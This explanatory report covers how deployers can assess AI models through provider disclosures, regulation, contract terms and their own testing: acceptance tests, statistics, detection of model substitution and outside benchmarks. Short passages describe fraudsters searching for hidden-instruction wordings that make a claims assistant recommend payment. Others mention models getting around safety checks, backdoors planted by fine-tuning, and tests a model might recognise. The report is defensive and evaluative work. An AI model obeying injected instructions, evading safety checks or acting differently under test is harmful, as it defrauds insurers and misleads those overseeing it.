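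Much of what providers publish concerns misuse by customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic's regular reports on people who tried to use Claude for malicious purposes, its figures on banned accounts, and its commitment to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 level. The misuse reports might help a fraud team, but they are not meant to warn an insurer that the model has been misreading invoices.

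### Whom the law makes providers tell

Laws on frontier models generally require developers to report incidents to authorities, but none of the three laws described here entitles deployers to a copy of the reports. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's law will require a report to a new state office within 72 hours.

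Data protection law requires providers to notify their customers of some incidents and changes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer is normally the "controller" of the personal data in its claim files, and a model provider that handles the data on its behalf is the "processor". A processor must notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay, and must announce new sub-processors so that the controller can object. Under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy rules, a contractor that handles patient data for a health insurer must report a breach to the insurer within 60 days of discovering it.

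The AI Act also requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and to inform deployers where applicable. This duty, like the Act's other high-risk rules, does not apply yet. Because it falls on the system provider, a bank that buys hiring software would hear from its vendor, which would first have to learn of any fault in the model. The written agreements that the Act requires between system providers and their suppliers could cover notice of such faults.

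No law in the EU, California or New York appears to give deployers a general right to be told that a model has become less accurate, that its filters have changed, or that another customer has found a serious fault in it. The closest requirement is the duty to keep the Article 53 documentation current, but the standard form has no field for any of this information.

The insurer can try to fill the gap by contract. The lawyer Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, suggests asking whether the provider can make material changes to the service without notice, and whether the customer can keep the existing version for a reasonable transition period. He also recommends a right to leave if a change seriously disrupts the business, and a way to export data and configurations in a usable form. An integrator that needs the insurer's business is more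 likely than a large provider to accept such terms. It might agree to pass on every notice within two working days, and to keep the old model available until the insurer has tested the new one or the provider shuts the old one down.

Walter's last question is about the customer's plan B, which the insurer can prepare without anyone's agreement. Running its 2,000 test claims through another company's model twice a year, at the same 30 cents a request, would cost $1,200 a year in model fees.

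## Terms that governments and regulated buyers obtain

An insurer that spends $300,000 a year has little chance of changing a provider's standard terms, but some buyers can demand more. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts through which US federal agencies buy most everyday goods and services. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026.

GSA put the text in a memo, RGO-2026-01, as a "class deviation" from its published regulations. An earlier edition of the memo, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains how such deviations work. GSA's contracting officers, who sign for the government, may use new language immediately and must use it from the effective date. The language stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after public comment. Officers may add it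 to an existing contract, but must give the vendor something in return.

### What the clause covers and overrides

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A public agency that bought the insurer's claims assistant would get the clause's protection, but an agency that hired a consultant who drafts reports with Claude normally would not.

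Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over any conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A vendor therefore cannot promise notice of changes in the contract and later remove that promise through its online terms. The vendor's own terms still govern any subject on which the clause contains no promise, so an "as is" disclaimer could still apply there.

The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause sets no error rate, so even the federal government has not obtained a promise that a certain share of answers will be right.

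### Notice, successor models and tests

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about what private buyers could borrow from the clause.

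This duty covers much more than OpenAI's standard promise to email customers about lost functionality. For example, it would have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have met the deadline, since it began withdrawing the update after three days.

The seven-day deadline starts when the contractor identifies a change, so the clause does little about faults that nobody has noticed. A contractor that rarely tests its service will identify fewer changes to report. Anthropic's notice about the Claude Sonnet 4 fault came five weeks after the problem began, but it would have been on time if the engineers had identified the fault only in early September. A contractor could also argue that misrouted requests are an accident rather than a change.

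Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old one. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The insurer's test of 2,000 past claims takes about 67 hours of checking, so two handlers working on nothing else could just about complete it twice in 15 days.

For API customers, 30 days adds little, since they can usually run a retiring model beside its replacement for at least 60 days. The clause would help more with chat products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days after announcing it, and a federal agency could have asked for 30 days if the successor counted as a major version. But vendors choose their own version numbers, so the boundary between major and minor versions could cause disputes.

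The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the live system at any time. The contractor must use best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for this. Testing the live system covers the vendor's filters and prompts, which a test of the bare model would miss.

Vendors had reservations about these tests. The trade group comment *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to describe its benchmarks in advance and give vendors time to fix any problems. A vendor could fairly complain if it lost a contract over a test it had never seen. But a vendor that knows the questions can tune its model to them, and the results would then be a less reliable guide to ordinary use.

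#### How much the qualifiers weaken it

"Reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" are both promises to try. American courts often treat them as roughly equivalent, although lawyers usually regard best efforts as stricter. Under either term, a contractor that gave no access to a successor model could defend itself by showing that it had made a sensible attempt, for instance with evidence that the developer had too little computing capacity to run both models.

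The duty to give notice is firmer because it has no "efforts" qualifier, but it depends on what the contractor identifies and on what counts as material. The government's strongest right is to suspend use of the model at any time, which requires no cooperation from the contractor. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems.

A contractor's liability for decommissioning costs (the costs of removing the system) is modest. If the government terminates for cause, that liability cannot exceed 25% of the affected order, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On a $300,000 order, the size of the insurer's, the cap would be $75,000. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each, and the cap on an order at that price would be 25 cents.

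### When another company controls the model

Many federal contractors sell software built on a model that another company runs. When that company decides to retire the model, the clause only requires the contractor to pass on the retirement notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. According to Zava's reading of the text, the 30-day requirement does not apply in this case.

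Suppose an agency had bought claims software built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on Wednesday 30 September 2026, and the integrator could have waited until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving it 54 of the 61 days' notice. OpenAI may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model, in which case the agency could have had one week. Any cloud platform or reseller between the integrator and the developer might take a few more days to pass on the notice.

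This exception is hard to avoid, because an integrator cannot keep a model running after its developer has switched it off. The buyer's protection therefore depends on the developer's retirement policy, which the integrator did not negotiate. An agency that wants a real trial period would do better to require the integrator to keep a second, already tested model ready for use.

The contractor must also pass the clause's duties down to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. The final text defines a subcontractor broadly enough to include a supplier that only processes the data, which seems to cover a provider that answers an agency's requests through its API. The definition would not cover the developer of a model that the contractor downloaded and runs itself, because that developer never receives any data. In that case, the contractor alone is responsible to the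 government for the model's behaviour.

Contractors must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors and can use written attestations from them to show compliance. Contractors must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The prime contractor, the firm that signed with the government, remains responsible throughout.

A small integrator must notify the agency of any serious change in the model within seven days of identifying it, but Anthropic's standard terms give the integrator no right to be told about changes. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, raised this problem with the first draft. If the integrator does not identify a change, it has nothing to report, and the agency does not learn of the change from it.

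### From the March draft to the final text

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and initially gave vendors two weeks to comment. The law firm Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) linked the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's demand to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

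In response to such refusals, the draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". A powerful buyer can use its position to remove a provider's safeguards as well as to learn about them.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer. The June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract (law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The table shows some of the other changes.

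| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, expressly including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of models from US companies free of foreign control | Contractors need not pass rules on foreign control down for fully open models or open-source components |
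| Political neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | Same principle without the example | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four roles, including developer and integrator | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
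| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped, and due only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Industry got much of what it wanted. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that in August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and in the final text they broadly do.

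The software industry association BSA asked GSA to apply the clause only to model developers and exempt companies that deliver a finished service, unless they build custom systems for the government. It thought service providers were unlikely to be able to comply. GSA still covered service providers that handle government data. Developers that publish only a model's weights also don't qualify for the exception for fully open models, which requires them to disclose code and data too.

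The terms most useful to an ordinary deployer barely changed through two rounds of lobbying, which suggests that vendors can accept them. The March draft already contained the seven-day notice, the 30-day and 15-day trials and the right to run benchmarks. GSA later softened some of them. The March draft had required the contractor to supply the testing tools outright, and it had no exception for models that another company retires.

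### What the critics still say

Much of the remaining criticism concerns politics. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, considers the principles on bias unworkable both technically and contractually, and she said "Hallelujah" when they disappeared from most of the clause (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The principles come from a July 2025 executive order that GSA cannot repeal.

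GSA did not remove them altogether. Contractors must still supply documents about them on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the government should test for bias but worries that officials could label any content ideological and refuse to work with the model's maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the duty to prioritise objectivity to pressure a vendor, but thinks there is less scope for this than in the earlier drafts.

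These objections matter to private deployers too, because providers generally sell one model to everybody. If a provider retrained its model to pass a federal test of ideology, an insurer using that model would receive the same changes, perhaps without knowing what the federal agency had asked for.

Industry groups also still had concerns in October. The Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomed many improvements but said that several parts could keep technology companies out of the public market. Agencies would then have fewer models to choose from, which is the main drawback of demanding terms that other customers do not get.

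### Documents under M-26-04

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-26-04 to implement the executive order on bias. Whenever a federal agency buys a large language model, the memo requires the agency to obtain at least four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs.

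The large providers already publish nearly all of this, so the minimum gives the insurer little new information. It is more useful when the seller is an integrator or reseller that would otherwise pass on nothing.

Agencies that need more can also ask how the developer trained the model, how it tested for bias, which controls an organisation can set, and whether another company has modified the model. The last answer would be particularly useful to the insurer, because the developer's system card does not describe the product on sale if a reseller has added its own filter or standing instructions. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and GSA's June draft likewise protected trade secrets and source code.

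GSA's March draft had a longer list, including known limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance figures, but it covered only existing documentation. A vendor that had never measured how well its product reads scanned forms would have had no figures on that to hand over. Neither GSA nor OMB requires vendors to test their products for a particular agency's work.

The government also sees some models before their release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving it access to leading models up to 30 days beforehand, according to the Lawfare article on the administration's licensing system. Insurers get no right to see what the government finds.

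### Banks and insurers under DORA

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. All such contracts must state where the supplier processes data, commit the supplier to helping with incidents, and provide for the return of the firm's data when the contract ends or the supplier fails.

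Contracts need stronger terms if they support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, operations or compliance with the law. The firm decides which functions qualify, subject to its supervisor's review. The insurer might reasonably decide that the claims assistant is not critical if its handlers could go back to reading files without help. That would be hard to argue if it had halved the claims department since adopting the assistant.

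The table compares some of these stronger terms with the providers' standard ones.

| DORA requires | The standard terms offer |
|---|---|
| Precise performance targets | No uptime figure in Anthropic's main terms or in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement |
| Access, inspection and audit by the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor | OpenAI allows one audit a year, limited to how it handles data, and may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits |
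| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | OpenAI emails customers about updates that materially reduce functionality; Anthropic's main terms have no equivalent |
| A transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service | Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason |

An insurer that relied on these terms alone for a critical function would therefore break the law. It would need an addendum from the provider, and a customer of its size may not be able to get one. The insurer would face the fines and corrective orders for a missing clause, so the provider's main reason to agree is that it wants financial customers.

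The large cloud platforms want regulated customers, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft have drawn up contract terms for the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Buying a model through a platform may be the easiest way for a small insurer to comply. However, Microsoft does not run Claude on Azure, so a right to inspect Microsoft's data centres would reveal little about Claude's processing of customer data. On any platform, an auditor can check how the host runs a model but will not find the developer's training records there.

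EU rules let insurers and other financial firms pool their audits and split the cost, instead of each sending its own inspectors. Firms may also use certificates and outside audit reports, but for critical functions they cannot rely on those alone indefinitely. A firm can start with a SOC 2 report, but supervisors expect it to consider whether the report's scope is adequate.

DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the three large cloud platforms but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. National authorities must tell financial firms about the risks that the supervisors identify in their recommendations. This gives customers more information than the AI Act does, since incident reports under that law go only to authorities.

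DORA was written for outages, cyberattacks and failing suppliers, so a model that starts misreading more invoices could still meet every uptime target. The firm may include an accuracy measure in the performance targets, but DORA doesn't specify which one. GSA's clause is stronger than DORA on changes in a model's behaviour but weaker on audits and exit.

#### American banks

US bank regulators ask for similar terms but do not require them. Joint guidance issued in June 2023 by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lists subjects for banks to consider in supplier contracts, including performance measures, audit rights, subcontracting, limits on liability and termination.

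The guidance acknowledges that a bank may have little bargaining power. In that case, the bank should work out what risks the missing terms leave and whether it can accept them. If not, it can choose another supplier, do the work itself, or negotiate jointly with other banks. Earlier guidance on models, from 2011, expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as their own, and to plan for a vendor withdrawing one. A bank whose provider refuses an audit can still satisfy its examiners, but it has to do more of the checking itself.

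### Which terms a private buyer could copy

Zava recommends that buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The easiest terms to copy require little of the vendor and give the buyer something it can observe.

The insurer could ask an integrator for 30 days of access to both models, notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change, and a copy of any retirement notice from the model developer within five business days. It could also ask for permission to run its own tests on the live product. Zava suggests trying each right during the pilot, because a vendor that cannot provide a testing interface before the sale is unlikely to build one afterwards.

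Two less prominent terms are also worth copying. When the contract ends, the federal contractor must permanently delete government data, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, and document the deletion. An ordinary deletion record might list only the uploaded files. For products that act in several steps, the contractor must also supply a summary of the actions the product records, such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. The insurer could use this summary to find out whether a bad letter resulted from a missing document or from the model misreading one.

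The insurer could improve on the federal wording, because it does not have to write one clause for thousands of vendors. It could replace "reasonable efforts" with a duty to keep the old model available for 30 days, unless the developer has shut it down, and treat any change of model identifier as a new major version. A contractor that breaks its promise to GSA may lose only the contract, but the insurer could specify a remedy for breach, such as a refund of the rest of the year's fee.

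Other terms depend on the government's buying power. A vendor that refuses GSA's clause risks losing sales to many agencies, whereas refusing the insurer loses it only one customer. The insurer could not realistically get terms that override everything the vendor publishes or that bind a model developer it has never dealt with. Its chances would improve if it joined other insurers in asking for identical terms.

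The government also has some advantages that no private buyer can negotiate. Federal law generally stops agencies from promising to cover another party's losses without limit, because Congress has not approved the money. Vendors therefore have to drop or rewrite clauses requiring the customer to indemnify them in federal contracts, whereas the insurer's liability to OpenAI under its indemnity is uncapped.

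Private buyers may still benefit from the terms the government has obtained. An integrator that sells to federal agencies has to set up a process for reporting harmful changes, and adding the insurer as a recipient would take almost no extra work. The insurer should therefore ask each bidder whether it already sells under clause 552.239-7001 and, if it does, request the same notices.

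## What deployers can test for themselves

An insurer that builds its own claims assistant can test it without the provider's help, using thousands of past claims whose outcomes it knows. Testing an integrator's finished product is harder, because a private customer lacks the contractual right that US federal agencies now have to benchmark the live service. An insurer buying such a product should test it during the pilot or get that right in writing.

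### Acceptance testing on real claims

Acceptance testing means checking whether a product does the buyer's job well enough before relying on it. The insurer can draw test cases at random from last year's claims, because the project team would probably pick tidy files that it already understood. A random sample will contain few unusual cases, though. If 1% of claims arrive in Polish, 2,000 random claims will include about 20 of them. The insurer can add another 300 Polish claims, report the error rate for Polish claims separately, and give them a 1% weight in the overall rate.

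The insurer should write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees an answer. A wrong amount, an invented policy number or a missed earlier payment would count, but a clumsy sentence would not. This choice can greatly change the score. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, poses professional questions about 100 PDFs that contain footnotes and exclusions like those in an insurance policy. It credits an answer only if it meets every one of the experts' criteria. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. The benchmark has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per PDF. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with its misses scattered at random, would pass only about a third of the PDFs, so the same performance could be scored as 92% or 33%.

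Graders should not know which version of the assistant wrote a draft, or whether a person wrote it. Mixing in letters that handlers wrote last year keeps the grading blind and gives the insurer a human error rate for comparison. An assistant that gets 3% of claims wrong compares well with handlers who get 4% wrong, but not with handlers who get 1% wrong. Having another model do the grading would save many hours, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so people should at least regrade a sample.

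The insurer should also keep the test set private so that vendors can't tune their products to it. Public benchmarks have this problem, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student to the SAT. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on private test sets or held-out answers. The insurer's own developers can also inflate the final score if they rewrite the prompt until the assistant does well on the 2,000 claims. They should adjust the prompt on one part of the set and keep the rest for the final test.

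Finally, the test should cover the whole product, including the software that splits long files, the filters and the claims handler. The insurer can test its handlers by planting mistakes in 100 drafts and counting how many they catch. If the assistant makes mistakes in 3% of drafts and the handlers catch 80% of them, 0.6% of letters go out with a mistake, or 6,000 a year. Raising the handlers' catch rate to 90% would halve that, and may cost less than a better model.

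### How much a clean result proves

If the assistant handles 300 test claims without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At any higher rate, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. More generally, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is approximately 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p.

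The table applies this to the insurer's one million requests a year, with two minutes of checking per test.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a year at that rate | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 67 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 |

The test in the last row would cost $9,000 in model fees and $40,000 in staff time at $40 an hour. The total is about a sixth of what the insurer pays the provider each year. That might be worthwhile for detecting an error that could ruin a policyholder, but probably not for detecting a misspelt street name.

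Most tests will find some failures. If a test finds 60 failures in 2,000 claims, the measured rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. At one million claims a year, that is about 23,000 to 38,000 errors.

Comparing two versions takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose the old version is right 95% of the time and the insurer wants to know if the new one has dropped to 93%. The standard formula, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, is

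n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200 cases for each version.

A check on 200 cases would detect the drop in accuracy only about 13% of the time, even though the drop would cause 20,000 more errors a year. The insurer can test fewer claims if it gives both versions the same ones, because only the claims on which the versions disagree then affect the comparison. If the new version alone fails on 4% of claims and the old version alone fails on 2%, about 1,200 claims are enough to detect the drop.

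### Why the true position may be worse

These formulas assume that the tests are independent and that the test cases resemble live ones. Neither assumption holds completely for the insurer. If the 300 clean tests used ten invoices from each of 30 repair garages, and the model reads a given garage's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the insurer has effectively run only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is 10%, not 1%. Shared causes also bunch errors together in live use. When one handler misreads an invoice, the others usually don't make the same mistake that week, but one model may misread every invoice of that type.

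A deployer's own tests can also miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 100,000 requests will happen about ten times a year at the insurer, but a test of 2,000 claims has only a 2% chance of including even one. The insurer can write artificial cases to test for serious failures it can think of, such as a file that mixes up two patients with the same name, but not for those nobody has imagined.

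Attackers make the problem worse because they look for failures deliberately. If one wording in 1,000 of a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend payment, a test of 300 random wordings would find no failures about 74% of the time. A fraudster who tried 1,000 wordings would have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then use it on every claim and sell it to others. A failure rate therefore means little here, and the insurer would learn more by paying someone to attack the assistant for a week and recording how long they took to succeed.

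### Checking which model is answering

The insurer also needs to keep getting the model it tested, or a good test result may no longer apply. A seller can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights with less numerical precision. Several research groups have developed ways to detect this without access to the seller's systems.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts many times to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compared the answers position by position. If answers differ more between the two sources than within each source, the API is probably not running the same version of the model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as quantisation. It detected complete swaps more reliably, though it missed about a quarter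 of swaps between closely related Llama models. In summer 2024, the researchers audited 31 services that host Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

This works for Llama because anyone can download a genuine copy to compare against. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more sensitive method that also needs the genuine model running locally. Nobody outside the provider has a copy of Claude or GPT-6, so testers of these models have to compare a service with the provider's official API, or with the same service's earlier answers.

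#### Comparing a reseller with the official API

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, take the first approach. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so one might pick 7 in 40% of its answers and another in 25%. The researchers send each of five such prompts 50 times, compare the pattern of choices for each prompt with a stored pattern from the official API, and combine the five comparisons into one probability.

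The experiments covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and all 240 ways of substituting one for another. Detection rates were high even between models of the same family. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of up to 96 cents for the reference pattern.

*KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of what the genuine model knows, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. Across 16 live services, the test raised no false alarms and caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money.

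Unofficial resellers are the clearest reason to run such tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of them for experiments. Of 24 model services tested from three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The insurer would not knowingly buy from an unofficial reseller, but a small integrator looking for a discount might. The study left out documented channels such as Azure, so it is not evidence that the large cloud platforms swap models.

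A failed check also does not prove that the model was swapped. Miao and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a swapped model from a hidden prompt or an added tool, and for some models even minor changes in settings trigger it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses sellers who swap the model for only a fraction of requests. Partial substitution leaves most answers normal and a few very unusual, while an honest seller's settings tend to shift all the answers slightly, so the method looks for the outliers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) instead concerns whether an API delivers the level of reasoning effort that the customer bought.

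Few real customers ask for a random colour 50 times, so a dishonest seller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An insurer with finished claims software may be unable to run the test at all, because the software may accept only claim files. It would then need the integrator to run the test and show it the results.

#### Comparing a service with its own past

When the insurer buys directly from the provider, the insurer's only reference is the provider's API. It cannot tell whether it got the right model on the first day, but it can detect later changes.

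*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes a test for model changes that uses the probabilities some APIs return for the most likely next words. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with downloadable weights, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked about earlier shifts, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services available through the marketplace OpenRouter return the probabilities.

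*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, presents a method that needs only the model's output text. The researchers search for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first word. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. They sent about 15 requests a day to each of 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

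The insurer could run a check like this at very little cost, but the method may not work on the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API, which lacks the randomness settings. It can also easily miss faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 serving faults affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. At that rate, about 430 of the insurer's 2,700 requests that day would have been affected. Fifteen daily test requests would have had a 93% chance of including at least one affected request at the peak, but only a 14% chance on a day when the fault affected 1% of requests.

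An alarm shows that something changed, which could be an improvement or new chips. The sensible response is to rerun the acceptance test. Stronger proof would have to come from the provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes audits based on verifiable computation, in which the provider would do extra computing so that an auditor could check that it ran the model it claimed.

### What independent testers add

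The insurer can test only a few models thoroughly, so it needs help choosing which ones. It can compare results from independent testers, who run the same questions on all the leading models.

For an insurer worried about invented facts, the most useful public figure may be the hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on factual questions across many topics. The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

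Deployers need to read the rate alongside accuracy. In an invented example, one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, or 236. Another answers only 400 correctly but gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or 66. A claims handler would be safer with the second model but would get fewer correct answers from it.

The overall ranking barely reflects this difference, because avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of the firm's index. That is how GPT-6.2 Astra could come second. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm revised the questions in October, so the later rate of 59% does not establish that OpenAI's models have become worse. The questions also test recall, whereas the insurer's assistant mostly reads facts from a file it is given.

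Epoch AI's November study is closer to acceptance testing. Its staff gave six models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this gap. The study covers one research organisation's work, and an insurer might find that the two models rank the other way round on its claims. But the insurer could easily use the same method, and it has far more past cases to test with than Epoch does.

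### What no outside test reveals

Testing a model's answers doesn't give deployers access to what the provider knows about it, including results the provider chose not to publish. The insurer can discover that the assistant does badly on Polish claims, but not whether the cause was too little Polish in the training data or a later stage of training, so it can't predict which other languages the assistant will handle badly.

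The most serious gap in deployers' own testing is rare behaviours. Anthropic reported an upper limit of 0.01% for the share of answers in which a model got around safety checks during its own staff's use. At that rate, a test of 2,000 claims would have only an 18% chance of including even one case, while a provider that handles a billion requests would have 100,000 cases to study. Some behaviours might never appear in a random sample. Miao and colleagues mention malicious fine-tuning that plants a backdoor, and if a particular phrase triggers it, ordinary claims won't contain that phrase.

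The insurer's tests do have one advantage over the provider's. When the insurer tests with real claims sent through the live product, the test looks like ordinary work, so neither the model nor the provider can easily treat it differently.

### Running a downloaded model

A deployer that downloads a model's weights gets a fixed version of the model and access to its internals. The deployer can rerun a test on exactly the same model a year later and keep using that model for as long as it has the hardware to run it.

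These advantages largely disappear if another company hosts the model. The 11 Llama services that differed from Meta's weights were all hosted. Log-probability tracking found 37 changes, 34 of them in hosted copies of downloadable models. An insurer that wants a fixed version has to run the model itself, or at least rent the machines and install its own copy.

The insurer then has very little recourse if something goes wrong. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carry permissive open-source licences. The two most common, Apache 2.0 and MIT, provide the model "as is", without warranty and with broad exclusions of liability. The insurer has no fees to recover, since it paid none. The licences also don't settle who holds rights in the training data, so a publisher could still bring a claim against the insurer, which would have no indemnity from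 the provider. Another 15% of the models had no explicit licence, which leaves it unclear whether a company may use them.

The insurer also has no supplier to call if the model starts producing garbled letters, so its own staff have to find out why. One engineer on $150,000 a year would cost half of what the insurer now pays for the API, before any hardware. The insurer could buy support from a specialist firm, which might commit by contract to uptime and repairs, but probably not to accuracy.

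A model with open weights may also perform worse. On Artificial Analysis' index in late October, the best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights Moonshot published a week later), scored 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. That gap may matter little for reading invoices, and the insurer can find out by running its 2,000 claims through both models.

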